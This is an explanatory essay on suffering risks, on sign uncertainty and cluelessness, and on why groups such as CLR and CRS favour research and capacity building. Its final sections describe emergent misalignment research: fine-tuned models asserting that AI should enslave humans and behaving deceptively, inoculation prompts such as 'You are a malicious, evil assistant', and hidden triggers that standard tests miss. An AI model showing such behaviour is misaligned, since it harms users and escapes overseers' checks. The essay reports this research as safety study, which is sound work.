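# Research and Capacity Building as Robust Bets Against Suffering Risks

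## Suffering risks, uncertain signs and what is meant by capacity

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all that has existed on Earth. A small number of researchers and donors treat preventing such outcomes as their main aim. Many of them are in or near effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. They cannot tell whether many of the actions they could take would reduce suffering or add to it. They therefore put much of their time and money into research, training and organisations, which they expect to stay useful whichever course of action turns out to be right.

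### S-risks and the people who work on them

Definitions of s-risks differ slightly. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* uses a 2016 wording by Althaus and Gloor, "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". In *A typology of s-risks*, Tobias Baumann (2018) requires suffering several orders of magnitude above today's level, so he excludes factory farming, though he thinks it is bad. Others reserve the term for futures worse than human extinction. *'S-risks'*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes such futures as very unlikely, and much less likely than extinction, but says the future will very likely contain at least some suffering, potentially on very large scales. Anyone who quotes a probability for s-risks should say which definition it uses.

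Baumann sorts s-risks by how they would come about. Incidental s-risks arise when someone pursuing another goal, such as cheap production or scientific knowledge, ignores or accepts the suffering this causes. Agential s-risks arise when a powerful agent intends harm, whether out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Natural s-risks arise without a powerful agent, for example if wild animals lived and suffered on many planets. Baumann adds that the scenarios he can name might be only a small fraction of all s-risks, including those nobody has thought of yet.

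80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on s-risks, and it lists two key organisations in the field.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) studies worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, above all conflict between powerful AI systems. It also trains newcomers and makes grants. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR asked donors for $400,000 towards the following year's budget, mostly to hire researchers and a community coordinator.

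The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) has a wider remit, covering all sentient beings, and works mainly on ethics and prioritisation. On its *About us* page, CRS warns that efforts to reduce suffering could cause more harm than they prevent.

### Size and sign

That warning concerns sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does good or harm on balance. A donor who pays for vaccines may not know whether the money will save 50 lives or 500, but this uncertainty about size is tolerable because more money does more good either way. If an action could as easily cause 500 deaths as prevent 500, working harder or persuading others to join in may multiply the harm.

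Brian Tomasik's *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013) illustrates the point with seat belts. In 2005, a friend objected to Tomasik that nobody can add up the million consequences of an action. He replied that we can assume the unknown consequences cancel out. Safer seat belts prevent injuries, and their other effects are as likely to be good as bad, so he concluded that seat belts are good. In the 2013 essay, he writes what he would now say to his younger self.

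Tomasik uses seat belts to show how an intervention can look good or bad depending on which effects are counted. Seat belts save lives, so there are more people, each of whom eats over a thousand chickens in a lifetime and roughly ten times as many fish, which makes seat belts look bad. But safer cars also lead to more driving and more parking lots, and paved land has fewer small wild animals that live short lives and die painfully, so seat belts look good again. More driving also means more greenhouse gas, more climate change and more political instability, which could harm the chances of compromise in the far future, where the most is at stake, so seat belts look bad once more. On the other hand, people who see fewer early deaths around them may feel less threatened and think further ahead. Tomasik stops there, though the list of effects could continue.

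At every step, the younger Tomasik counts the effects he can see and assumes that the others cancel out. His answer changes each time the line between seen and unseen effects moves, so it depends on where he happened to draw that line. One can accept this point without sharing his view of parking lots.

The same problem arises much closer to s-risks. Nearly everyone approves of preventing human extinction. In *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, Teo Ajantaival (2025) relays the comparison that preventing extinction without otherwise improving the future is like buying more tickets in a lottery whose possible outcomes include s-risks. Someone who cares mainly about suffering cannot infer from the general approval that preventing extinction does more good than harm. Mistakes could also do serious harm. Ajantaival observes that if reducing s-risks could be the best thing someone ever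 does, increasing them could be the worst.

### Four ideas about not knowing

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Nick Bostrom (2014) calls an idea or fact a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn a conclusion about what to do. He imagines a hiker who fine-tunes her bearing and works out how much water she can safely pour away to travel faster, then notices that the magnet in her compass has come loose. She no longer has any reason to trust the direction she was trying to travel in more quickly.

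Such considerations often come in a series, with each one reversing the conclusion of the one before. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder. His longest example is whether to fund nanotechnology. The first argument is for funding it, because it could benefit medicine and provide clean energy. The second is against, because terrorists and armies could use it for new weapons of mass destruction. The third is for, because someone will develop it anyway and it had better be responsible people. The fourth is against, because the responsible people are already ahead and extra money only shortens the time left to prepare. The fifth is for, because nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way. Bostrom adds several more steps and sees no reason to think that the series ends there.

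Bostrom suspects that people with very broad altruistic aims run into these reversals more often than others do, partly because they get less feedback. The basics of living an ordinary good life are known because billions of people have tried it, whereas nobody has practiced improving the next billion years. He proposes some partial remedies, including building capacity.

If the reversals never stop, the result is cluelessness, which means having no justified view on which of two actions has the better total consequences. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes a harmless form from a serious one. An example of the harmless form is deciding whether to help an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which alters who meets whom and even which children they conceive, and the effects continue for centuries. These effects do not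 cancel out. If an action has *n* independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of *n*, so 10,000 effects leave a gap of about 80. But for every way that helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could. The two possibilities should get the same probability, so they make no difference when you compare the expected value (the average outcome, weighted by probability) of each action. They are therefore no reason not to help her.

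In what Greaves calls complex cluelessness, there is no such mirror image. There are some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences would systematically tend to be substantially better than the other's, some reasons to think the reverse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent, but not how those survivals affect the size of the population. Those effects may well be larger in total than the benefit counted. There are serious arguments that a larger population is good and serious arguments that it is bad, but they concern different matters, so one cannot simply give each side equal weight.

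Greaves allows that a sceptic may be right to dismiss this worry. On the sceptic's view, a rational person settles on some probability, takes the expected value, and has nothing special left to worry about. Many philosophers and effective altruists have argued against cluelessness on other grounds. *A list of resources on Cluelessness* (Buhler, 2025) lists about a dozen attempts. The concept is useful for what follows but remains disputed.

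People who do take complex cluelessness seriously often don't assign an action a single expected value. Greaves explores the idea that such a person should hold a set of probability functions, one for each weighing that the evidence leaves open. Each function yields its own expected value, and together these form a range called an imprecise expected value. Suppose, with invented figures, that the bednet donation has an expected value of +10 relative to not donating on one reasonable weighing of the population arguments, and −4 on another. The range from −4 to +10 has no definite sign, while a range from +2 to +10 would be positive, though still imprecise.

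A range that straddles zero differs from a tie, because a small bonus to one side always breaks a tie. If the bednets get a bonus of 1, the range becomes −3 to +11, which still straddles zero. So a modest extra argument for an action may still leave the choice unsettled. What a person may do then depends on the decision rule. Under the most liberal rule that Greaves considers, an action is permissible unless some alternative does better on every weighing, so donating and keeping the money are both permissible. Under the most restrictive rule, neither is permissible.

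The donor in that example at least knows what the arguments are about. Unawareness means not having conceived of some possible outcomes, or having conceived of them only in coarse outline. Baumann's medieval scholars, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb, are an example of the first kind. The phrase "humans settle space" is an example of the second, because it covers both gentle and monstrous civilisations. DiGiovanni (2026), in an essay also called *Cluelessness*, uses unawareness to argue that no action, including capacity building, is justified over any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

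### Two ways for an action to be robust

People who accept even part of this will look for actions whose justification does not depend on the most uncertain questions. *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni's November 2025 memo for CLR, calls an action robust to the extent that the argument for its being net-positive is not sensitive to factors that are unusually hard to estimate. DiGiovanni splits robustness into two parts and credits the framework to Anni Leskelä.

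Both parts concern a target variable, the thing in the world that the action is supposed to shift. An action has outcome robustness if moving that variable in the chosen direction would be good on balance. It has implementation robustness if it would move the variable as intended, without side effects that outweigh the gain. One can write the total effect of an action roughly as

(value of moving the target by one unit) × (how far the target moves) + (value of all side effects).

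Outcome robustness depends on the sign of the first factor. Implementation robustness depends on the sign of the second factor and the size of the last term. Seat belts do well on both factors, because fewer injuries are good and seat belts reduce injuries. All of Tomasik's reversals come from the last term.

DiGiovanni illustrates a failure of outcome robustness by comparing space colonisation by humans with colonisation by a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Many people who work on AI safety want to ensure that humans do it, but DiGiovanni thinks it unclear which would be better. Each category covers a huge variety of futures, and the comparison may depend on exotic matters such as dealings with alien civilisations. Baumann's typology gives a less exotic reason for doubt, which is that sadism, tribal hatred and the appetite for revenge, the motives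 behind many agential s-risks, are human traits. Someone could succeed completely at keeping humans in charge and still not know whether this had reduced future suffering.

DiGiovanni uses AI safety work to illustrate implementation robustness. Suppose that keeping humans in control is good. Safety research might still make control less likely by making AI companies complacent, so that they take more risks. Or it might succeed in making control more likely but, as a side effect, also raise the chance of a great-power war with new weapons of mass destruction. DiGiovanni warns that people tend to check one kind of robustness and forget the other.

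### What people mean by capacity

Everything discussed so far, from seat belts to AI safety work, is a direct intervention, meaning an action intended to change an outcome itself, such as a policy or a change in how an AI system is trained. Capacity, by contrast, is the knowledge, skilled people, money, contacts and institutions that people can later put to many uses. In its strategic plan, the Center for Reducing Suffering describes its goal as building capacity over long timescales, so that people trying to reduce suffering in the future start from a better position than those doing so today. Five forms of capacity come up often.

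- Research stores knowledge, including knowledge of which actions would backfire. CLR has a strand of work called strategic readiness, on when and how to intervene, and has kept much of it private.
- Training stores skilled people. CLR ran its fifth summer fellowship in 2025 and took only four fellows, despite record applications, in order to keep the standard of mentoring high.
- Institutions store the ability to act together over a long period. CRS has in mind a movement that stays stable and keeps healthy norms after its founders have moved on.
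- Networks store contacts and trust. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans*, the staff proposed to earn a reputation with AI companies and government AI safety institutes, because many promising technical measures would have to pass through them.
- Savings store spending power. Patient philanthropy, the practice of investing money now in order to give it away later, is the pure case, and CRS cites it as the inspiration for its whole strategy.

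A single project can build several of these at once, and it can also turn into direct intervention. CLR's 2025 plan filed its experiments on language models under "capacity-building research" because they would bring both expertise and contacts. By the end of that year the team had led work on inoculation prompting, a technique that steers what a model learns from its training data, and researchers at the AI company Anthropic had found it effective against some kinds of bad behaviour. Because the technique changes how an AI system is trained, it raises the same questions about sign as any other direct intervention, even if the work is labelled capacity building.

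Savings in a bank account are at the other extreme, and most of what CLR and CRS do lies somewhere in between. The usual reason for this work, as 80,000 Hours gives it, is that information about s-risks is still so uncertain that current work tends to be either research or movement building, and that people should understand the area well before they try to achieve anything substantive in it. The strategy is to spend most of the resources available for reducing s-risks on capacity for as long as the sign of the known direct interventions remains uncertain, expecting that better-informed people with the same aim will later use that capacity on interventions that do reduce s-risks.

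## The case that research and capacity are good bets whatever intervention proves right

Tomasik responds to the seat-belt problem by not trying to solve it now. Later generations will be better equipped for the hard questions, so he would leave those questions to them and work on whatever will help them. He calls this "punting to the future". (In American football, a team punts when it gives up the ball in return for a better position on the field.)

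Others have given similar advice for different reasons, and together they offer four arguments. First, later agents will know more than we do, so we should equip them. Second, general resources are useful for many possible plans. Third, waiting keeps options open. Fourth, when it is so uncertain whether the known interventions help or harm, further inquiry has a higher expected value than gambling on one of them. People usually make these arguments together, but any of them could fail while the others hold.

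### Later agents will know more

Tomasik compares acting on today's knowledge to Socrates trying to work out whether the Higgs boson exists. Socrates could not have settled that question, but he could encourage people to think about intellectual matters in general, which eventually produced results. Altruists today face open questions in physics, neuroscience, the mathematics of infinity and the values of humans and other animals. Donors who pick an intervention now do so without the answers, which Tomasik expects to radically change what people think they ought to do.

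He also warns that knowledge could grow so quickly that one party overrides most of what everybody else cares about. He would rather people made faster progress on ethical and social questions than on technical ones, and then decided slowly what to do with the results. He therefore prefers the slogan "more wisdom" to "more intelligence".

Tomasik supports this by imagining an effective altruist in 1800 who knows little or nothing of modern economics, game theory, biology, psychology or probability theory. If this man tried to pick the concrete issue that would matter most centuries later, he would almost certainly get it wrong. But he might guess that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit all sides were worth promoting. Tomasik thinks promoting them may have been close to the best thing the man could have done, and may be among the best options today.

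One problem is that Tomasik drew up the man's list in 2013, knowing how the two centuries had gone. Greaves and William MacAskill give a less favorable example in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), which defends the view that effects on the far future matter most in many of today's decisions. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. These people would probably never have considered the value of bringing the scientific and industrial revolutions forward, and might instead have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. They would presumably have called this spreading wisdom, so advice to promote wisdom would not have prevented the mistake.

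Greaves and MacAskill raise this case as an objection to their own view but don't think it weakens that view much. They argue that a rational person can group all the possibilities she hasn't thought of into a single catch-all and continue to compare expected values. They don't explain how she should value that catch-all.

DiGiovanni makes a different objection. He agrees that promoting peace and reflection in 1800 would probably have helped people over the next two centuries, but he does not find this surprising, because human welfare in that period depended mostly on social and economic forces acting on human biology. The far future may depend on things with no precedent in that period, such as how superintelligent machines settle space. Success over two hundred years on one planet is therefore only weak evidence about effects on a cosmic scale.

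The record also looks worse if animals count. DiGiovanni points out that a stable civilisation may have helped factory farming to grow. This should trouble anyone concerned with s-risks, because it shows how a rule that served one group well can fail once we also count a much larger group whose welfare depends on different things. He adds that some dictators of the last century had reflected a good deal on utopian philosophy.

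A defender could reply that weak evidence is better than none. It would decide the matter if everything else balanced exactly. But if the other considerations leave it unclear whether the overall effect is good or bad, weak evidence doesn't settle the question, just as the small bonus didn't settle it for the bednets. The example of the altruist in 1800 illustrates well how badly people choose concrete causes for the distant future, but it gives much less support to the claim that broad causes turn out well.

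### General resources serve many plans

Someone who doesn't know which plan will prove best can still acquire what most plans would need. Bostrom compares the problem to chess. No player can calculate every line to the end, so players look some moves ahead and then judge the position by rough measures, such as how many pieces each side has, how freely they can move and how safe the king is. A player with more pieces and more room is usually better off, however the game continues. As equivalent measures for someone trying to do the most good, Bostrom tentatively suggests wisdom, international peace and cooperation, and faster progress in some technologies but slower progress in others.

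The comparison is limited because a queen helps only the player who owns it, while money, knowledge and technology also help people with other plans, including bad ones. Tomasik therefore leaves technology and economic growth off his list of robustly good causes. Utilitarians disagree about whether faster technology is good on balance, and the doubters include some who are hopeful about the future and some who worry mainly about suffering.

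Tomasik applies the same test to four goals that the philosopher Nick Beckstead proposed in a 2013 talk: better coordination, more capable individuals, better motives and better access to information. Tomasik accepts coordination and motives, but he is less sure about information and least sure about capability, because both speed up dangerous developments along with the safeguards. Bostrom similarly recommends building a civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely, and he would put less weight on its powers and more on its propensity to use them well.

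Bostrom also gives an example of how a small general improvement could do harm. A secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list so that nobody has to type in every address by hand. This takes almost no effort and makes everyone's work slightly easier. But its main effect might be to bring advanced AI a little closer, in which case the secretary has probably made the world worse in expectation.

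So this argument supports fewer kinds of resources than the word "general" suggests. A resource with many uses is valuable to a donor worried about s-risks, but also to anyone else who gets hold of it. She therefore has more reason to fund researchers who share her worry, or to save money she controls, than to fund education or economic growth at large.

Research is hard to evaluate because insights tend to spread from one field to another. In 2008 Tomasik asked people at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, what they were working on that was so much more important than other people's projects. They described work in mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science, none of which seemed to him even ten times better than what clever academics were doing. He concluded then that the institute's work was perhaps not so important, but later decided that he had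 underrated the academics.

Tomasik would rather have 1,000 papers on future suffering plus 1,000 on dung beetles than 1,001 papers on future suffering and none on dung beetles. This preference is in slight tension with his doubts about spreading information. It also weakens the case for donating to a specialist s-risk institute. If ordinary scholarship adds to the same stock of wisdom, the specialists have to show that their additions are worth considerably more per dollar. Tomasik thinks they can, because he expects studying how to reduce future suffering to be many times more important than studying beetles, though perhaps not many orders of magnitude more.

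### Waiting keeps options open

Bostrom first suggests that people who suspect they are missing a crucial consideration avoid acting hastily, particularly in ways they cannot undo. Actions are often irreversible, so waiting keeps more options open.

Money is the easiest resource to save for later. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, credits the idea of patient philanthropy to the economics researcher Philip Trammell and describes donors who might invest for a century or more before giving. Greaves and MacAskill propose that a whole society could do something similar by setting up a sovereign wealth fund to benefit the far future, which would pay out only when someone found an action with sufficiently large expected benefits. The obvious danger is that a later government would take the money and use it badly.

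They think that growth would outweigh this danger. A 90% chance of misuse over a century comes to only about 2% a year, while risky investments such as shares and housing returned around 7% a year after inflation between 1870 and 2015. At that rate, one dollar becomes about $870 after a hundred years. If the fund has only a one-in-ten chance of escaping misuse, the expected sum is still about $87.

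Greaves and MacAskill expect lower returns in future, which would change the result a lot. At 3% a year, the same calculation gives about $1.90, and at 2% about 72 cents, which is worse than spending the dollar today. The calculation also assumes that misused money is simply lost. That may be too optimistic for a fund meant to prevent s-risks, since somebody could spend the money in a way that adds to suffering.

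A few long-lived funds provide some evidence of how long such arrangements last. In 1790, Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 for Boston and £1,000 for Philadelphia, most of it to be paid out after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990, Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. Texas has had a Permanent School Fund since 1854. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that if such funds failed at 2% a year, the Texas fund would have had about a one-in-thirty chance of surviving to the present, so they consider 2% a conservatively high estimate. They also say they know of no large number of failed government funds that would make the survivors unrepresentative.

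Over longer periods, the evidence is worse. *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, an online discussion of very long-run saving, notes that no institution is known to survive from the Greco-Roman world of some 1,900 years ago, and that many Buddhist institutions in India also disappeared. It also mentions endowments that survived but did things their founders never intended. The Texas fund is probably a better guide than the Greco-Roman institutions for a wait of a few decades, but not for a wait of a thousand years.

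Bouchard raises a different difficulty. Suppose a donor gives away $10 billion now through GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, and the recipients invest it in an index fund that grows at 7% a year. The money grows as it would have if the donor had kept it, so growth alone is no reason to keep it. This is a good objection to waiting when the intended recipients are alive and can hold money. But most possible victims of s-risks do not exist yet, and many of them might not be human, so nobody can give them the cash. A donor who saves on their behalf needs a different justification, namely that someone will later know better how to spend the money.

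Saving money to spend later also makes sense only if there will still be good opportunities to fund. If the main chance to prevent s-risks passes before the money is spent, waiting will have done little good. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, consider whether there will still be many ways to improve the far future in the coming decades, even after substantial investment in the best ones, and they reach no firm conclusion.

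### Inquiry against a gamble

Tomasik denies that robustness is a form of risk aversion, though capacity builders may seem to care more about avoiding harm than about the good a bolder plan might do. Someone who only wanted to be sure of having a positive impact could play chess with residents of a home for the elderly, while the way to minimise harm relative to doing nothing would be to do nothing. He recommends neither as a way to do the most good.

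He argues that on many concrete issues, an action is about as likely to do harm as good, like a bet with equal odds of winning or losing a million, which is worth nothing on average. Exploring further has a better chance of an expected value well above zero. He allows exceptions because people can also "go too meta". For example, he would spread concern about wild-animal suffering now, without waiting for the rest of society to catch up.

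Greaves and MacAskill set out the argument more carefully. Their benchmark from global health is that $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.025 lives, or one life per $4,000. They suppose that, on present evidence, no direct attempt to improve the far future beats the best near-term spending. They also suppose that, with enough further information, at least one such attempt would very probably turn out to be much better, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet. A society could then fund research into these attempts. The research could do more expected good than bednets even though none of the interventions under study does so yet, because the findings could make all later spending more effective. Decision theorists call this the value of information, and the argument here is an informal version of it. The version of the essay that Oxford University Press published in 2025 keeps the proposal.

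They developed this argument to answer people who think the far future is out of reach. A donor facing sign uncertainty fears instead that she will make the far future worse. For her, research has to find an intervention with large effects and also show whether those effects are good or bad, reliably enough that the next discovery is unlikely to reverse the answer.

Tomasik has a toy model in which a boy called Andrew changes his mind about donating blood as he meets new considerations, each scored for or against donating. He first sees people having needles stuck into them at a blood drive and decides not to take part (−1). He becomes a donor when he learns that donated blood saves lives (+3), then stops when he becomes a deep ecologist and decides that a longer human life does too much damage to nature (−5). Next he comes to care about the individual animals that human activity kills (−2).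 He starts donating again when he learns how much wild animals suffer anyway, and that human activity seems to reduce their numbers (+10). Finally, he notices that giving blood takes time (−1). The running total goes from −1 to 2, −3, −5, 5 and 4.

Andrew can treat his five discoveries as a sample of all the considerations he might find. Their average is +1, with a standard error of 2.6, so he can infer almost nothing from them about whether the next ones will be for or against. With 100 discoveries of similar spread, the standard error would fall to about 0.6, and an average of +1 would be some evidence that the remaining considerations are favorable on average. On this model, inquiry helps even if it never uncovers every consideration.

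The model assumes that future discoveries resemble past ones. Tomasik notes that later discoveries might be larger, since each may have to overturn everything before it. Magnus Vinding, who writes on suffering-focused ethics, told him that such discoveries probably depend on one another in complicated ways and that even a person's values are open to revision. Bostrom's nanotechnology example looks much like the case that worries them, because each step reverses the previous answer. If that is typical, a longer list of considerations does not bring Andrew much closer to a stable conclusion.

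People can learn by trying things as well as by studying. *The Learning Trap* describes a simulation in which agents that kept trying options did well across 300 runs, while one that stuck with the default gained nothing. But the learners' attempts also generated data about which options were better, and people trying to prevent s-risks rarely get that kind of feedback.

Bostrom would invest in analysis to find missing considerations, but he would also take other precautions. He would change his estimates less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another such argument will probably follow. To handle uncertainty between moral theories, he imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. He also suggests that a person whose altruistic reasoning keeps reversing might give more weight to nearer and more convenient aims, including her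 own interests, until her reasoning settles.

The last item on Bostrom's list is developing the capacity to deliberate wisely. He says that something in this direction seems robustly desirable, but concedes that a crucial consideration could show it was the wrong thing to do. He still thinks it a reasonable guess. The concession is hard to avoid, because the case for capacity assumes that undiscovered considerations can overturn almost any recommendation, and it would be odd to exempt this one. The case can still hold if capacity is less likely than the alternatives to need reversing, or if the people who have built it are better placed to notice when it does.

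### Which arguments depend on shared values

Tomasik thinks the biggest danger in leaving problems to future people is that they may be intelligent but not care about what we care about. He thinks selection pressure will probably make them intelligent, but nothing similar protects values, and the values we might endorse on reflection are a tiny part of all possible ones. He therefore wants to pass on today's values in broad outline, while leaving later generations free to drop moral views that seem silly once people understand the universe better.

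This danger is most serious for the argument that later agents will know more. For someone who wants to prevent suffering, their knowledge is a reason to equip them only if they will want to prevent it too, or will at least make concessions to people who do, as Tomasik hopes a wiser majority would. A knowledgeable civilisation that was indifferent to suffering would use its knowledge for other things. The argument from general resources has the same weakness if someone else ends up with the resources.

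The arguments for waiting and inquiry can work over a few years without successors who share one's values, but over several generations none of the four arguments does. A donor who keeps money in her own account for ten years, and gives it away once the evidence has improved, depends on nobody's values but her own. The same is true of a researcher who drops her plan after finding that it would backfire. Other people's values start to matter when the wait outlasts the person or when others have to act on the findings. The century-long fund needs trustees who still care about its mission. The research that Greaves and MacAskill propose is useful only if later governments or philanthropists "take due note" of the results.

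### The strategy applied to s-risks

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is planning for several generations, so it needs such successors. In its strategic plan, CRS says that society shows too little moral concern for beings without a political voice, that nobody gets reliable feedback on what works for the long-term future, and that most research on that future is about existential risk or AI safety. CRS cannot assume that better-informed people will take up its aim, and much of the plan is about persuading them. CRS wants to give a broad set of people compelling reasons to take the suffering of all sentient beings seriously, whether or not they fully agree with its views.

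CRS nevertheless says that it is misguided to think purely in terms of the number of people involved. It also wants stability, healthy norms, better-developed ideas, and contacts with relevant people. This makes sense because the strategy is meant to help future suffering reducers, and a movement that doubled in size while its members forgot why they cared about suffering would have little to offer them.

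The research programme follows from the same uncertainty. CRS wants it to be open-ended and to draw on many disciplines, and does not mind whether its own staff do the work. It plans to pass the results to the effective altruism and animal advocacy movements, and hopes they will adopt some of the suggestions as priorities. Citing psychological research, it warns that people tend to settle on a single focus area too early. It therefore remains agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI, since it does not know whether, when or in what form powerful systems will emerge. Its interactive chart, updated in December 2025, shows how its activities are supposed to reduce suffering. Readers can click on each arrow to see how confident CRS is in that step and what the step assumes.

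CRS draws on patient philanthropy and regards many of its activities as investments in a better ability to reduce suffering later. The purpose is similar, but the returns are much harder to check than those of Franklin's fund, whose trustees could look up its balance in any year. A movement's norms have no such measure, and a group whose culture is getting worse may be the last to notice. An organisation that invests in people and ideas therefore has to find other ways to tell whether its capacity is growing.

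The strategy also doesn't require everyone to work on movement building or abstract research. Tomasik believes that our actions matter mainly because they prepare our successors to think carefully and act well, but that concrete projects can do this too. Someone who studies how to reduce wild-animal suffering in the near term may lead others to take the problem seriously, and they may then be more cautious about spreading wildlife to other planets. Similarly, tackling a hard philosophical question may inspire more reflection than telling people that reflection is important. He says that how to balance concrete projects with movement building and abstract research is up for debate.

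This makes the position more attractive to people who want to get something done, but it also makes capacity building harder to distinguish from direct intervention. Almost any project teaches or inspires somebody. If that were enough to make a project a robust bet, the seat-belt campaign would qualify, even though its effects on chickens, parking lots and the climate would still be uncertain. A donor who supports a concrete project for its lessons still has to consider its other effects.

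## The case for building capacity with conditions on when to use it

A middle position lies between saving capacity for whatever use later people find and acting on today's best guess. Its supporters develop particular interventions now, study separately when those interventions would be safe, and wait to use them until the right conditions are met.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is the main example. Its plan for 2025, by Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook, splits research into two parts. CLR planned to put most of its effort into "capacity-building research", experiments on language models that it wanted outsiders to be able to understand and judge. For the other part, "strategic readiness", it planned to imagine how AI might develop from systems close to today's, work through scenarios, and model what an intervention would do under different conditions.

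A paper can build CLR's reputation at an AI company before anyone knows whether using its results would reduce s-risks. The researchers assessing readiness can keep concluding that it is too early to use the results, without the other researchers losing their skills. But capacity building stays separate from the decision about when to use it only while the research doesn't itself affect how companies train AI.

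### Why CLR studies personas

In its 2025 plan, CLR considered three topics for the experiments: how models come to have different personas, how they behave in long interactions with one another, and how AI assistants could help with strategy research. CLR intended to choose based on tractability, fit with the team, and opportunities for collaboration. These are sensible criteria for building capacity, but research on a topic that meets all of them could still do little about s-risks.

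The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose to study model personas. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains that nobody has access to the future systems that worry CLR's staff and that no single path to catastrophe stands out as likely, so it is hard to work backwards from preventing s-risks to a particular experiment. CLR therefore wants research that would be useful in many scenarios, which applies the argument from general resources to the choice of a research topic.

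CLR uses "persona" loosely to mean a collection of traits that tend to go together. Language models learn from text in which a character who enjoys cruelty, for example, may also tend to lie, so training that strengthens one trait may bring out others. CLR is most concerned about sadism, spitefulness and punitiveness because they would give a powerful AI a motive to create suffering. Such an AI could do worse than one that is merely indifferent to humans, which might destroy everything of value.

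As a target, preventing malicious personas does well on outcome robustness. It is much harder to see why more sadism in powerful AI systems would be good than to doubt that human control of the future would reduce suffering. The side effects are less clear. CLR's researchers expect that preventing such personas would reduce both s-risks and existential risks (risks of extinction or a comparable permanent loss). Most people would count both as benefits, but someone who doubts that human survival reduces suffering on balance would be unsure whether reducing existential risks is good.

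### Emergent misalignment

The persona research grew out of a surprising experiment. In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, including CLR researchers, took models that already behaved well and fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on a small, specialised set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the set as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning to the user.

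The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to assert that AI should enslave humans, give malicious advice and behave deceptively, even when the subject had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Qwen model from Alibaba, though even those models sometimes behaved well. A later version in *Nature*, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page summarises, reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

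When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a computer security class, they no longer found the broader misbehaviour, so bad code alone does not explain it. The models seemed to respond to what the answers implied about the character giving them. A CLR researcher trained GPT-4.1 on answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Nothing in the training data was harmful, but the model then gave misaligned answers to the original test questions 15.9% of the time.

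Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for an explanation in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many separate features, and compared the features before and after the harmful training. One that they called a "toxic persona" had the strongest influence. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text associated with similar features in four other models, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This is fairly good evidence that personas are a useful way to think about these models, and that CLR picked a productive subject. It doesn't establish whether a much more capable AI would acquire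 malice in the same way.

### What inoculation prompting does

Once researchers knew that harmless-looking training could produce a malicious character, they wanted to prevent it. One method is inoculation prompting, which means asking for the unwanted trait during training. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

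Their explanation is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. The instruction doesn't account for the capital letters, so the model still learns to use them. For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, answers that cheated on their tasks, or unpopular tastes. This greatly reduced misbehaviour when the models were tested without the instruction, and they still learned the narrow task.

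Tan and colleagues also noticed that some later instructions could bring the bad behaviour back. This looked more serious six months later, when *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, including Tan, 2026) found that instructions similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misalignment even when they were harmless or meant the exact opposite of the prompt. Standard tests missed this because they did not contain the triggers.

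Other remedies had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress misalignment after training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 and still saw misalignment when a question contained cues related to code. They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

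Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, but think the remedies may still be worth using. Triggers were less of a problem when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, as it probably would in a company's main training. CLR's researchers have since worked on improvements. In one, Kajetan Dymkiewicz and colleagues added safe examples under varied instructions, and the unwanted behaviour fell to the level of a model trained on clean data.

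Suppose CLR had decided in October 2025 to recommend inoculation prompting on the condition that the technique passed the standard tests for emergent misalignment. The technique would have met that condition immediately, but by April the condition would have looked too weak, so CLR would have learned something important by waiting six months.

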